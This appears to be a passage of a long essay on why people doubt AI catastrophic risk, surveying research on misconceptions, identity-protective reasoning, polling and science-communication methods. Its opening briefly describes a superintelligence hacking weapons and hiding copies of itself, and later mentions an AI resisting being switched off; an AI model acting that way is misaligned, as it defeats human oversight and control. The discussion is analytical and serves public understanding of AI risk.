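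Swoboda and colleagues reply that once a superintelligence exists, the later checkpoints won't stop it. By definition it would far exceed people at planning and persuasion, so it could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems and hide copies of itself. This argument is too quick, because a system could be far better than any human at persuasion and still fail to persuade a suspicious general. Sceptics doubt the very claim that being cleverer than people makes an AI almost all-powerful.

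Their reply about the first checkpoint is better. To refuse to build a dangerous system, people have to recognise it in advance and agree to stop, which is hard when new abilities often surprise developers and companies are competing. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company joined.

The risk depends heavily on whether the checkpoints would fail separately or together. Suppose there are five, and each has a 42% chance of failing. If they are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.42^5, or about 1.3%. Now suppose the 42% is an average over two scenarios. There is an 80% chance that the world is calm and each checkpoint fails 30% of the time, and a 20% chance of a reckless race in which each fails 90% of the time. The chance that all five fail is then 0.8 × 0.3^5 + 0.2 × 0.9^5, or about 12%. Each checkpoint is as reliable on average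 as before, but the chance that all five fail is about nine times higher because a race weakens all of them at once.

These numbers are invented, but the calculation helps explain how the two groups of forecasters could reach such different estimates. The sceptics stressed that many separate things would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. The concerned group said that avoiding one would depend on many things going right, and that competition would make companies careless. Somebody could understand both positions and reasonably hold either.

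### Telling a misconception from a disagreement

The same remark from a doubter can reflect either a misconception or a considered objection, so the answer to a follow-up question is usually more informative than the remark itself. The table gives three examples, with made-up answers.

| A doubter says | Ask | Suggests a misconception | Suggests a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We can always turn it off." | Could a system have a reason to prevent that? | "No, it isn't alive, so it doesn't mind." | "Yes, but companies can limit its access enough to stop it." |
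| "AI has no goals of its own." | Could training produce an agent that works towards something nobody intended? | "No, it only follows its instructions." | "Yes, but testing would catch the serious cases." |
| "We have bigger problems." | Would you still think so if the chance of catastrophe were 10%? | "It can't be 10%, because computers don't hate anyone." | "No, but I think it's far lower, for these reasons." |

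The answers in the last column could all be wrong, but they count as disagreements because each one takes the argument as stated and rejects a particular claim in it. Evidence about access limits or testing could therefore resolve them.

It also helps to correct the suspected misconception and see whether the doubt changes. Suppose Dennis learns about the agent that ignored the coin, and can explain why it did that although nobody had programmed it to. If he becomes more worried, the misconception was probably supporting his doubt. If he doesn't, he may already have had another reason, or he may have just found one. He should then be able to say what would change his mind, as the sceptical forecasters did when they named a test that an AI might pass by 2030.

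Gail should face the same kinds of question. If she learns that the argument doesn't involve hatred and her fear doesn't change, she may not have been relying on the argument.

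## How much of the resistance comes from identity and distrust?

If Dennis learns how training works and still dismisses the danger, he may have found a good objection. He may also have friends who think only cranks worry about AI, and not want them to see him as one. Dan Kahan argues that motives like this lie behind many public disputes about science. He uses the term identity-protective reasoning for judging evidence so that one's beliefs stay in line with those of one's group.

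Kahan argues that adopting the beliefs of one's group is often sensible for the individual. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about climate change may lose his colleagues' goodwill, as may an English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. Neither can noticeably affect the climate, so a false belief about it does them almost no personal harm, while an unpopular one could harm them a lot. But when millions of people reason this way, the country suffers because it can't agree on what is happening to it.

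### More knowledge, wider gap

*The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) tested the common view that people underrate climate change because they know too little science. A representative sample of 1,540 Americans rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. They also answered 14 math problems and some basic science questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. Further questions sorted them by their values. "Hierarchical individualists" respect established authority and dislike interference with business, while "egalitarian communitarians" want more equality and more collective action.

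Concern fell very slightly as knowledge rose, with a correlation of −0.05 for science knowledge and −0.09 for numeracy (skill with numbers), whereas it should have risen if ignorance were the problem. Values mattered far more. Hierarchical individualists rated the risk 3.15 on average, and egalitarian communitarians rated it 7.4. People with better combined scores in science and mathematics were a little more concerned within the egalitarian group (a correlation of 0.08) and a little less concerned within the hierarchical group (−0.12), so the two groups were furthest apart among the people best equipped to follow the evidence. The same thing happened with nuclear power.

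These correlations are tiny. A correlation of −0.12 means that test scores account for about 1.4% of the variation in concern within that group. The study is good evidence that knowledge doesn't close the gap, but weaker evidence that knowledge widens it much. It also can't show why the groups disagree. Kahan and his co-authors called their explanation provisional and asked for experiments to test it.

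Kahan, in *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, later tried to measure what people know about climate science separately from which side they are on. Most of his test questions began with words such as "Climate scientists believe", so that people could report the science without endorsing it, as a similar phrase had let them do with evolution. He also included harms that scientists don't expect, so that worried people couldn't score well by agreeing with everything alarming. One was a rise in sea level from the melting of the North Pole's ice cap, which wouldn't happen because that ice already floats.

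About 2,000 Americans took the test. Those who believed that humans are warming the planet scored no better than those who didn't, and people on the left and right did about equally well. They also made the same mistakes. At an average level of knowledge, a liberal Democrat had an 80% chance of wrongly saying that climate change will cause skin cancer, and a conservative Republican had a 70% chance. Yet the people with the highest scores disagreed most about whether humans are causing the warming.

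Ignorance of what scientists think therefore can't explain the political divide. But people can know which gas warms the air without knowing how it does so, and the psychologists Michael Ranney and Dav Clark dispute Kahan's view that learning more of the science does little to change belief.

Kahan is also sceptical of campaigns that tell the public how many climate scientists agree. In an Australian experiment with 90 people, hearing that 97% of climate scientists agree raised average agreement that carbon dioxide emissions cause climate change from 4.0 to 4.4 out of 5. But campaigners had spread similar figures in America for about ten years, and he finds no sign that public opinion moved. Outside the laboratory, people might see the 97% figure in a campaign video that called a Republican politician "radical & dangerous", which many Republicans would reasonably take as an insult. Opinion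 might have fallen without the campaigns, since their opponents were well funded too. But a statement about AI signed by many scientists could also fail to change opinion if one party began using it to mock the other.

### The gun-control table

In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan and three colleagues then asked people to interpret a small table of invented data. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of the problem.

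| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share of cities where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants didn't see the last column. Many people notice that 223 is larger than 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. The shares support the opposite conclusion, but calculating them takes effort.

When the data were presented as results for a skin cream, the more numerate participants did much better. When the data were about guns, people answered more accurately if the right answer suited their politics, and this gap was widest among the most numerate. Kahan argues that skilled people use their skill selectively. If the data seem at first to show that gun control fails, a supporter of gun control checks the sums, while an opponent accepts the first impression.

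Later studies support only part of this. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test on five contentious issues with a large representative sample of Americans. People were still more accurate when the result suited their politics. But numerate people were more accurate than less numerate people whether the result suited them or not, while Kahan's theory predicts the opposite for unwelcome results. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* found no political bias when 1,114 people interpreted data on subjects such as masks, lockdowns and vaccines, even though Americans argued bitterly about them.

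Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, asked whether the bias depends on how hard the calculation is. Participants judged, again from invented figures, whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for extremism, then saw the same problem a second time with some help. Instructions for doing the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. Seeing the problem twice can't explain the difference, because both groups did. An earlier study had made the figures more lopsided without supplying percentages, which hardly reduced the bias.

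People seem to fall back on their politics partly because the right answer is hard to work out. If that is also true when they think about AI risk, some of what looks like group loyalty could be a response to an explanation they couldn't follow.

### Trusting different people

The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 that much of the evidence for identity-protective reasoning on climate can also be explained by people trying to get the right answer but trusting different sources to give it.

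Suppose Priya and Tom are both 50% confident that a chemical is dangerous. One institute says it is and another says it isn't. Priya thinks the first institute is right 80% of the time and the second is no better than chance, and Tom thinks the reverse. After one report from each institute, Priya should be 80% confident and Tom 20%. After three independent reports from each, she should be 98% confident and he 2%. Neither has made a reasoning error or has a group to please, but they disagree more as they read more. Kahan found the same pattern among Americans who knew the most science.

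Kahan could reply that group identity decides which institute each person trusts. That is often plausible, but people can also choose their sources for ordinary reasons, such as a past mistake by one of the institutes. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations using a survey of opinions. The gun-control experiment is harder for Druckman and McGrath to explain, because participants only had to say what the figures showed. Stagnaro and his co-authors found a bias there that remained after they accounted for what people already believed.

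### Corrections seldom backfire

If people mainly defended their group, correcting them might strengthen their false beliefs. A famous 2005 experiment by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler seemed to show this. They gave people a news story implying that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion, and some versions added an official finding that it hadn't. Conservatives who read the correction believed in the weapons more strongly than those who didn't. *Nudges in a post-truth world* treats this "backfire effect" as repeatedly documented.

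Researchers have since found it hard to show that corrections backfire. According to *Processing political misinformation*, conservatives accepted the correction when Nyhan and Reifler tried again in 2006, and the paper's own two experiments found no sign that corrections backfired among people whose politics they went against. A related worry is that repeating a myth to deny it makes it more familiar and so more believable. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* traces the only clear demonstration of this to an unpublished study of a leaflet about flu vaccine.

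Even after a correction, people often keep using the false information in their reasoning. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* describes considerable evidence for this. Old ideas about the sun and the seasons linger in a similar way after a science lesson. Somebody who tells Dennis that engineers don't write an AI's goals line by line may have to tell him again, but is unlikely to entrench his mistake.

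### Is AI risk a party issue yet?

Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) found that in July 2023 about three in four Democrats, and the same share of Republicans, thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Whether the parties have since moved apart depends on which survey question is used. The table gives recent figures from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* and the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues.

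| View | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | Pew Research Center, June 2025 |
| AI's effect on the country over ten years will be negative | 41% | 36% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 |
| AI should be strictly regulated | 62% | 57% | Rutgers, July–August 2026 |
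| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 74% | 61% | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 65% | 53% | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 |

Republicans and Democrats report similar levels of concern and similar support for strict regulation, and majorities of both distrust the government and the companies. The Rutgers survey used a non-random online sample, so its figures are less reliable than the others. The widest gap, 22 points, is over whether the government has done too little, a question on which Democrats were judging a Republican administration.

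Much of the division seems to be about who is in charge. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI, compared with 54% of Democrats. By 2026, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to lack confidence. Rutgers found a similar reversal in confidence that AI will act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The two parties are unlikely to have learned opposite things about the technology in under two years.

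Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation and seven other issues better than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, which suggests that a question naming two presidential candidates mostly measures loyalty to them. Democrats and Republicans differ less on specific policies. In a 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans wanted a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*.

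In YouGov's polls, liberals have become more concerned about extinction and conservatives haven't, which is the clearest sign that catastrophic risk itself is becoming political. The issue could be starting to divide people politically as climate change did, or liberals may distrust AI more while a president they dislike promotes it. To look for Kahan's pattern, pollsters would have to check whether the parties are further apart among people who know more about AI. Annenberg reports its answers by party and by how much people use AI, but not by both together.

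For now, party explains little of Americans' general outlook on AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 39% of all adults and 41% of Democrats expected AI to harm the country. Other identities could also matter. A machine-learning engineer whose colleagues laugh at talk of extinction has something to lose by taking it seriously, and comparing Democrats with Republicans wouldn't reveal that.

### Warnings from people who sell AI

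Gottfried and colleagues found that only 8% of Americans have a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. Yet some of the best-known warnings about AI come from the people who run those companies.

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a law for leading AI companies. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules meant to control it for its own benefit.

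This can happen even with rules that sound strict. If testing and paperwork cost $50 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend half of one percent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $50 million in revenue would spend all of it. Amodei's plan is aimed at the leading companies, so it might spare small ones, and the waiting period would slow Anthropic too. But a rule that slows everyone also helps whoever is ahead stay ahead. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. Their support could mean that rivals agree about the danger, or that established companies want the same protection.

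A warning can also work as advertising. A company that says its product might one day overpower humanity is also saying that the product is extraordinarily capable, and investors may focus more on the capability than the danger. But most industries don't advertise by suggesting that their products could kill everyone, and a company that does so invites lawsuits and regulation. Advertising is a plausible motive, but nobody can tell from the warning alone whether a company has it.

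How much to discount a warning depends on how likely the speaker would be to give it if there were no danger. Suppose Moira, the nurse who relies on experts, is 50% confident that AI is dangerous. She thinks an AI company would warn the public 80% of the time if AI were dangerous, and 60% of the time if it weren't, because warnings are good for business. A warning from the company should raise her confidence to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. If she thinks a university scientist with no stake in AI would be just as likely to warn of a real danger but would give a false alarm only 20% of the time, a warning from that scientist should raise it from 50% to 80%.

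Moira is right to give the company's word less weight. But its warning shouldn't make her less worried, unless she thinks companies are more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. She should be just as careful with reassurances, since a company that would have to pay to comply with new rules has a reason to call the danger hype.

Motives matter less when a speaker gives reasons that a listener can check. Anyone can work through the table about disabling an off switch, and the arithmetic is the same whether Amodei or Sacks presents it. A person who says "they only want to sell it" and stops there has judged the speaker without examining the argument. Sacks may be right that the plan would favour big companies. That would be an objection to the plan, but AI could still be dangerous.

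Checking the argument doesn't remove all need for trust. A company decides which experiments to run and which results to publish, so outsiders may see sound reasoning applied to a flattering or frightening selection of evidence. This is a good reason to want independent tests.

Distrust of AI companies doesn't necessarily make people doubt the danger, either. Gail might doubt Anthropic's warnings and also doubt that it will build AI safely, which would leave her more worried. Democrats trust the companies less than Republicans do, yet YouGov's figures show liberals becoming more afraid of extinction than conservatives. In Engagious' focus groups, liberals also found the executives' warnings more convincing than conservatives did. So a general dislike of technology companies poorly explains why people reject the case for AI risk, though distrust of a particular messenger may still stop someone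 from listening.

### What identity can and can't explain

Identity and trust can explain why two groups with equal knowledge reach opposite conclusions, as in Kahan's test of climate science. They can also explain sudden reversals, such as when Republicans and Democrats swapped places on whether to trust AI. That swap did not require anyone to change their understanding of how a chatbot works.

Misconceptions explain the mistakes on both sides better than identity or distrust does. Rutgers asked people to judge 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate, and they got 48% right on average. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics of how AI works, but their average score was 49%. Party loyalty doesn't give people a reason to think that chatbots look up their answers in a database. It also can't explain why so many people who agree that AI is dangerous have trouble giving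 a reason. Most of the students who misunderstood natural selection in Shtulman's study accepted evolution, so their mistakes weren't a way to avoid believing in it.

Dennis could hear the same explanation of AI risk from someone he considers part of his own group. If he doubted it out of loyalty to that group, he may come to accept the danger. But if he also believes that a computer does only what somebody programmed it to do, he'll probably now worry about who is writing the program.

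## Which kinds of explanation produce lasting change?

To stop thinking that a computer does only what somebody programmed it to do, Dennis needs another idea that explains the same things better, and he needs to remember it next month. Researchers have tried many ways of giving people such ideas, mostly about climate change, physics and how the brain learns. Their results are hard to compare because some researchers tested what people could explain and others asked what they believed. Many also took their last measurement within an hour of the lesson.

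### A 400-word explanation

A mechanistic explanation sets out, step by step, how causes produce an effect. The one for global warming is short. Visible light from the sun passes through the air and warms the ground. The warm ground gives off energy as infrared light, which greenhouse gases such as carbon dioxide absorb, so the energy takes longer to escape into space. When people add more of these gases, the energy escapes even more slowly, and the Earth gets warmer.

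Ranney and Clark, in *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, surveyed 270 people, most of them visitors to parks in San Diego. Nobody mentioned that greenhouse gases absorb light, or that energy reaches the Earth in one form and leaves in another. Only 12% said that gases in the atmosphere trap heat, and 74% wrongly blamed damage to the ozone layer as a major cause of global warming. Yet 80% accepted that the world was warming. Like Gail, most of them accepted a conclusion without knowing the argument for it.

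Ranney and Clark then wrote a 400-word explanation, which takes about two minutes to read, and tested it on several groups. The table shows the results for 80 psychology students at Berkeley and 38 people who do paid tasks online. The students took their last test about four days after reading, and 28 of the online workers took theirs after five or six days on average. The researchers marked people's written explanations to produce the knowledge scores.

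| | Before | Just after | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' knowledge (0 to 9) | 3.8 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Students' acceptance (1 to 9) | 6.20 | 6.54 | 6.44 |
| Online workers' knowledge (0 to 9) | 1.9 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Online workers' acceptance (1 to 9) | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

The students' knowledge rose by 30% of the scale, and four days later they had forgotten hardly any of it. Their acceptance rose by only 4% of the scale, and by the last test that gain had shrunk to 3%, which was just statistically significant when tested only for a rise. Ranney and Clark prefer to express a gain as a share of the room left above the starting score, which turns the students' 4% into 12%. This is reasonable for people who start near the top, but it makes a shift of a third of a point sound larger.

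None of these comparisons included people who had read about something else. Some of the rise in acceptance may therefore come from people wanting to agree with a scientific text they had just read. That can't explain the knowledge scores, because wanting to agree doesn't enable someone to describe infrared light correctly. Acceptance rose about as much among the online workers who called themselves conservative as among the liberals. This is weak evidence against the fear that explaining climate science drives conservatives further away, although a sample of 38 could hide a fairly large difference.

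The study with the longest follow-up took place in a Californian high school, where 63 chemistry students had three 15-minute lessons in one week on how global warming works. One group also estimated six figures about climate change and then saw the true ones, while the other did the same with figures on unrelated subjects. Before the lessons, both groups scored below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 4 for explaining global warming. Three days after the lessons, the climate-figures group scored 1.20 and the other group 0.98.

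After 34 days, the group that had seen the climate figures still scored 0.8 points higher than at the start, compared with 0.3 for the other group. So the figures made little difference to how much the students learned but a large difference to how much they remembered. Ranney and Clark suggest that the figures helped the students remember the explanation. Even so, five weeks after 45 minutes of teaching, the group that had seen them scored less than 1 out of 4.

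### Guessing before seeing the answer

People who read a surprising figure can easily feel that they would have guessed it, but this is harder if they have already written down a wrong guess. In earlier research, Ranney and his colleagues found that people changed their minds more after reading a figure if they had estimated it first.

Ranney and Clark tested the effect of figures without any explanation by having 38 online workers estimate seven quantities related to climate change, then showing them the true values. Acceptance rose from 6.4 to 6.8, about as much as it had after the 400-word text. In a later repeat of the experiment, the gain lasted at least nine days. But participants' ratings of their own knowledge fell from 5.2 to 4.2 out of 9, whereas the students who read the explanation had felt more knowledgeable afterwards. It was reasonable for participants to feel less sure of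 themselves after learning that their guesses were far off, even though they now knew seven more facts.

Ranney and Clark also tested the opposite effect by showing students statistics that were true but misleading, like those published by groups opposed to climate policy. One was that the Earth cooled by 0.2 degrees Fahrenheit between 1940 and 1975, which leaves out the warming before and since. Among Berkeley students who saw two of these statistics, acceptance of climate change fell from 6.5 to 6.2. Another group saw eight and ended at 5.9. That group rated its own knowledge at 2.9, compared with 5.0 among students who hadn't yet seen any of the statistics. The students had moved towards the middle of the acceptance scale, so they were probably more confused than persuaded. The researchers spent an hour afterwards correcting the students' misunderstandings.

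Someone can therefore raise or lower acceptance by choosing a few surprising figures. They could easily do this with AI by showing people only the months in which test scores shot up, or only those in which they stalled. Ranney and Clark expect selected figures to sway people less once they have heard a full explanation, because people who deny global warming have no rival mechanism to offer. They didn't test this, and their reasoning would apply less well to AI risk, where critics do have rival accounts of what training produces.

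### When acceptance doesn't follow

Ranney's later work with a German team is less encouraging about acceptance. In *Increasing People’s Acceptance of Anthropogenic Climate Change with Scientific Facts*, Taube, Ranney and colleagues randomly assigned 178 people in Germany to read the 400-word explanation, a text that compared the atmosphere to a greenhouse but left out the chemistry and the two kinds of light, or a text unrelated to the climate.

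| Text | Knowledge afterwards (0 to 9) | Acceptance afterwards (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 400-word explanation | 4.57 | 7.00 |
| Comparison with a greenhouse | 3.38 | 7.05 |
| Unrelated text | 2.17 | 6.97 |

People who read the explanation knew roughly twice as much as those who read the unrelated text, but did not accept human-caused climate change any more strongly. In a second experiment, 219 people watched a four-minute video of the explanation, a video about the consequences of climate change, or no video. Only the explanation clearly raised knowledge. But acceptance rose about equally in both video groups, by 0.20 points among those who watched the explanation and 0.21 among those who watched the video about consequences.

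These results will disappoint anyone who hoped that science lessons would win people over, but they are better news for a teacher who wants to keep understanding apart from persuasion, because people learned how warming works from the text and made up their own minds. The results also don't settle whether such explanations can increase acceptance. Acceptance was already high among the German participants, and Taube and colleagues cite an independent American study in which a version of the explanation raised the amount people would give to a climate cause, with the largest effect among conservatives.

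*Addressing Global Warming Denialism* (Rotman, Weber and Perkins, 2020) makes the stronger claim that explaining the mechanism of global warming changes belief and that the effect lasts six weeks, but its data support this only indirectly. In the first of its three experiments, belief in global warming averaged 5.91 out of 7 among people who read about the mechanism, 5.79 among those who read about consequences, and 6.00 among those who read nothing. These differences are no larger than chance would produce.

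The claim depends on a mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another through a third. In an invented example of how this can mislead, a hundred people watch a video on the greenhouse effect and another hundred watch one on melting ice. The first group understands more afterwards, but the two groups end up equally convinced about climate change. Within each group, the people who understand more are also more convinced, perhaps because they already cared about the subject and paid attention. From these two facts, a researcher using mediation analysis would conclude that the first video increased belief by improving understanding, although it didn't increase belief overall.

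Rotman and colleagues acknowledge that understanding and belief are only correlated in their data. Their follow-up is also correlational. Of 149 participants, 92 came back after six weeks, and those who had understood more in the first session were more likely to believe in global warming. Those who believed in it were more likely to donate part of their fee to a carbon-offset programme. This is consistent with a good explanation having lasting effects, but also with thoughtful people being both better at understanding videos and more generous. There is much stronger evidence that the videos taught people something. In the second experiment, with 270 students, those who watched the mechanism video improved their written explanations by 1.20 points on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 0.55 for those who watched the consequences video.

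All these researchers got people's attention by asking or paying for it. When Taube and colleagues let 269 Americans choose a video of one to five minutes, or no video, they chose about two minutes on average. People who cared more about the environment chose slightly longer videos, though the difference could be due to chance. An explanation of AI risk would have the same trouble reaching someone like Dennis, who has no reason to watch it.

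### Naming the mistake

A mechanistic explanation can leave a misconception intact. A reader could learn about the role of infrared light in global warming and still partly blame the ozone layer. Refutation texts are meant to prevent this by addressing the misconception directly.

Medical students often think that blood slows down where an artery narrows, because cars slow down where a road narrows. An ordinary textbook would explain that blood speeds up there, since the same volume has to get through a smaller opening in the same time. A refutation text would begin with the comparison to cars and explain that it fails because blood, unlike traffic, can't bunch up.

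The usual theory assumes that people don't erase what they once believed, which fits the evidence that old ideas survive beside new ones. When an explanation mentions the old belief and then immediately corrects it, the reader has both ideas in mind and notices that they conflict. If the lesson succeeds, the correct idea wins when the two compete later. Someone who reads a textbook explanation that gives only the correct idea may store it separately and never notice the conflict.

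*Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) combined 44 comparisons with 3,869 participants and found that people who read refutation texts scored an average of 0.41 standard deviations higher than people taught in other ways, mostly with ordinary texts. At that size, a randomly chosen reader of a refutation text would outscore a randomly chosen person from the other group about 61% of the time. The advantage was no smaller in studies where the two texts were almost the same length, so it doesn't come just from giving people more to read.

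The true figure may be lower. Schroeder and Kucera estimated that it would fall to 0.28 after allowing for unpublished studies with poor results. The average advantage was 0.45 in journal articles but only 0.11 in six comparisons from dissertations. Students have to write up a dissertation whatever it finds, so this gap suggests that some weak results never reached the journals. Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, searched more widely, included 71 reports, 18 of them unpublished, and still found an advantage of about 0.37 for accurate beliefs. They found little evidence of bias. They also found no significant effect on attitudes, though only seven studies had measured them.

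On average, the advantage seems to last. Schroeder and Kucera found that it was 0.39 in same-day tests, 0.43 after eight days to a month, and 0.56 after more than a month. The last figure comes from only two comparisons with 164 people in total, and the true value could be anywhere from almost zero to about 1. The figures for different delays come from different studies, so they don't show how the advantage changed over time for any one group of readers.

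Studies that followed the same people over time show more mixed results. *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students* (Ferrero, Konstantinidis and Vadillo, 2020) tested refutation texts on 64 trainee teachers in Spain. The texts covered six of nine popular myths about learning. Immediately after reading them, the trainees believed the six refuted myths much less than the other three. Thirty days later, belief in the refuted myths had returned to about its starting level, though it was still somewhat lower than belief in the others. The texts had no clear effect on whether the trainees intended to use teaching methods based on the myths.

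The correction may have faded partly because of what the trainees heard outside the experiment. In about a quarter of their answers, they reported since encountering information that contradicted the refutation text. Myths about learning circulate in colleges and on training courses, whereas a student who learns that blood speeds up in a narrow artery is unlikely to hear the opposite. Dennis will also keep hearing people talk about AI as though someone had typed in its answers.

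In another experiment on myths about the brain, the effects did last a month. Lithander and colleagues gave some people a myth followed only by the words "This statement is false", and gave others a short explanation as well. The bare correction reduced belief as much as the explanation did, both immediately and a month later. *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* (2021) describes this experiment as highly puzzling. The result is less puzzling if the aim is only to change what people accept, because someone can stop believing a myth on a researcher's word without learning why it is wrong.

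Explanations should matter more when people have to explain something themselves, and there is some evidence for this. *Investigating epistemic emotions experienced while reading refutation texts* (2025) found that refutation texts improved people's written explanations but not their answers to true-or-false questions. A researcher who had used only true-or-false questions would have concluded that the texts didn't work.

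Naming the misconception doesn't always improve a good explanation. Versteeg, van Loon and colleagues (2020), in *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology*, gave 161 medical students explanations of problems about blood flow. Half also got a sentence that stated and rejected a common misconception. Both halves improved by about 22 percentage points. Students who got the extra sentence corrected 61% of the wrong answers they had been unsure of but only 36% of those they had been confident about. Yazbec, Borovsky and Kaschak (2019), in *Examining the impact of text style and epistemic beliefs on conceptual change*, had 157 college students read texts with and without refutations, on subjects from the colours of stars to inflation. They published their plan in advance and found no direct advantage for refutation.

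These two results suggest that much of the benefit comes from the explanation, and that the sentence naming the mistake helps some readers with some mistakes, though they don't overturn an average from dozens of studies.

### From a spring to a table

The physics educator John Clement developed a teaching method that begins with a correct belief students already hold. Many students say that a table doesn't push up on a book lying on it, because a table can't push anything and is only in the way. This is wrong, since the book would fall if nothing held it up. But nearly all of these students agree that a spring pushes back when you press down on it.

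Students who are simply told that the table is like a spring tend to reject the comparison because a table looks rigid. Clement therefore used intermediate cases, which he called bridging analogies. Students consider a book on a soft foam pad, which sinks a little and pushes back, and then a book on a thin board that bends. They are asked at what thickness the board would stop pushing. No thickness seems right, so they have a reason to think that the table bends too, by an amount too small to see. The teacher can then explain that the bonds between the table's atoms behave like tiny springs.

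In a 1993 study, Clement reported that high school classes taught this way improved far more on physics problems than classes with ordinary lessons. The lessons also included a lot of discussion and some demonstrations, so the analogies may not explain all of the improvement. But the method makes sense because students have to test whether the comparison holds, whereas most writers just assert that one thing is like another.

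An unexamined analogy can also teach the wrong thing. A real greenhouse stays warm mostly because the glass stops warm air from escaping, which isn't how carbon dioxide warms the Earth. Taube and colleagues found that their greenhouse text taught people less than the full explanation. The test slightly favored the full explanation, because a third of the marks were for distinguishing incoming from outgoing light, which the greenhouse text didn't mention.

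### Asking people to explain

Most people think they know how a zip works until somebody asks them to describe it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In their experiments, people rated how well they understood everyday devices, then rated themselves lower after writing out step by step how some of them worked.

In 2013 Philip Fernbach and three colleagues asked Americans to rate how well they understood policies such as a flat tax or a market in permits to emit carbon. When participants had to explain how a policy would produce its effects, they rated their understanding lower and their opinions became more moderate. People who listed reasons for their position didn't become more moderate. In a further experiment, those who had tried to explain a policy were less willing to donate a small bonus to a group that shared their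 view of it.

This finding became popular because it offers an easy way to calm an argument, and both Ranney and Clark and Taube and colleagues cite it in support of mechanistic explanation. But in 2021 Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio published three close, preregistered replications. Participants again rated their understanding lower after trying to explain a policy, yet their opinions did not become more moderate. Asking people to explain a policy therefore seems to reliably show them that they know less than they thought, without reliably changing what they think should be done.

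Asking people to explain how a zip works can show them that they don't know, but it also doesn't teach them. It might be useful just before a lesson, though, because people who have noticed a gap in their knowledge may read more carefully to fill it. Ranney and Clark asked people to explain global warming before giving them the text. Taube and colleagues left that step out of their first experiment with texts, and mention the omission as one possible reason why acceptance didn't rise. Danielson and colleagues describe a direct test of a similar idea with refutation texts, in which people who answered questions beforehand had an advantage over those who didn't.

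### Answering the objection a person actually has

A writer has to guess what readers misunderstand, but in a conversation people can explain what they think. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand used this advantage in the 2024 trial of chatbots and conspiracy theories. More than 2,000 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. An AI model then responded to that evidence over three rounds of messages, while a comparison group discussed an unrelated topic with it. The conversations about the evidence reduced belief by about 20%, and the reduction was just as large two months later.

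The follow-up was unusually long for a study of a single short conversation, and the comparison group makes this result more convincing than most of the ones about climate change. A professional fact-checker also examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged none to be false.

In 2025 the same researchers tested which part of the conversation mattered by comparing versions of the chatbot that each lacked a different feature. The effect disappeared when they stopped the AI from using facts and evidence, while other changes made little difference. Other work from that year found that the conversations still reduced belief when participants thought they were talking with a human expert. The evidence therefore seems to matter more than the novelty of talking to a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that facts persuade people better than stories is consistent with this.

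It's less clear why the change in conspiracy beliefs lasted when most of the persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations about British policy wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer before following up, which may explain some of the difference. A conspiracy theory also often depends on a few factual claims, such as that jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel. Once somebody learns that steel loses much of its strength long before it melts, that claim no longer supports the theory. An opinion about tax or immigration depends on many facts and on values, so one conversation is unlikely to settle it. The loss-of-control argument is probably somewhere in between, since it depends on factual claims about training but also on judgments about what future systems will do.

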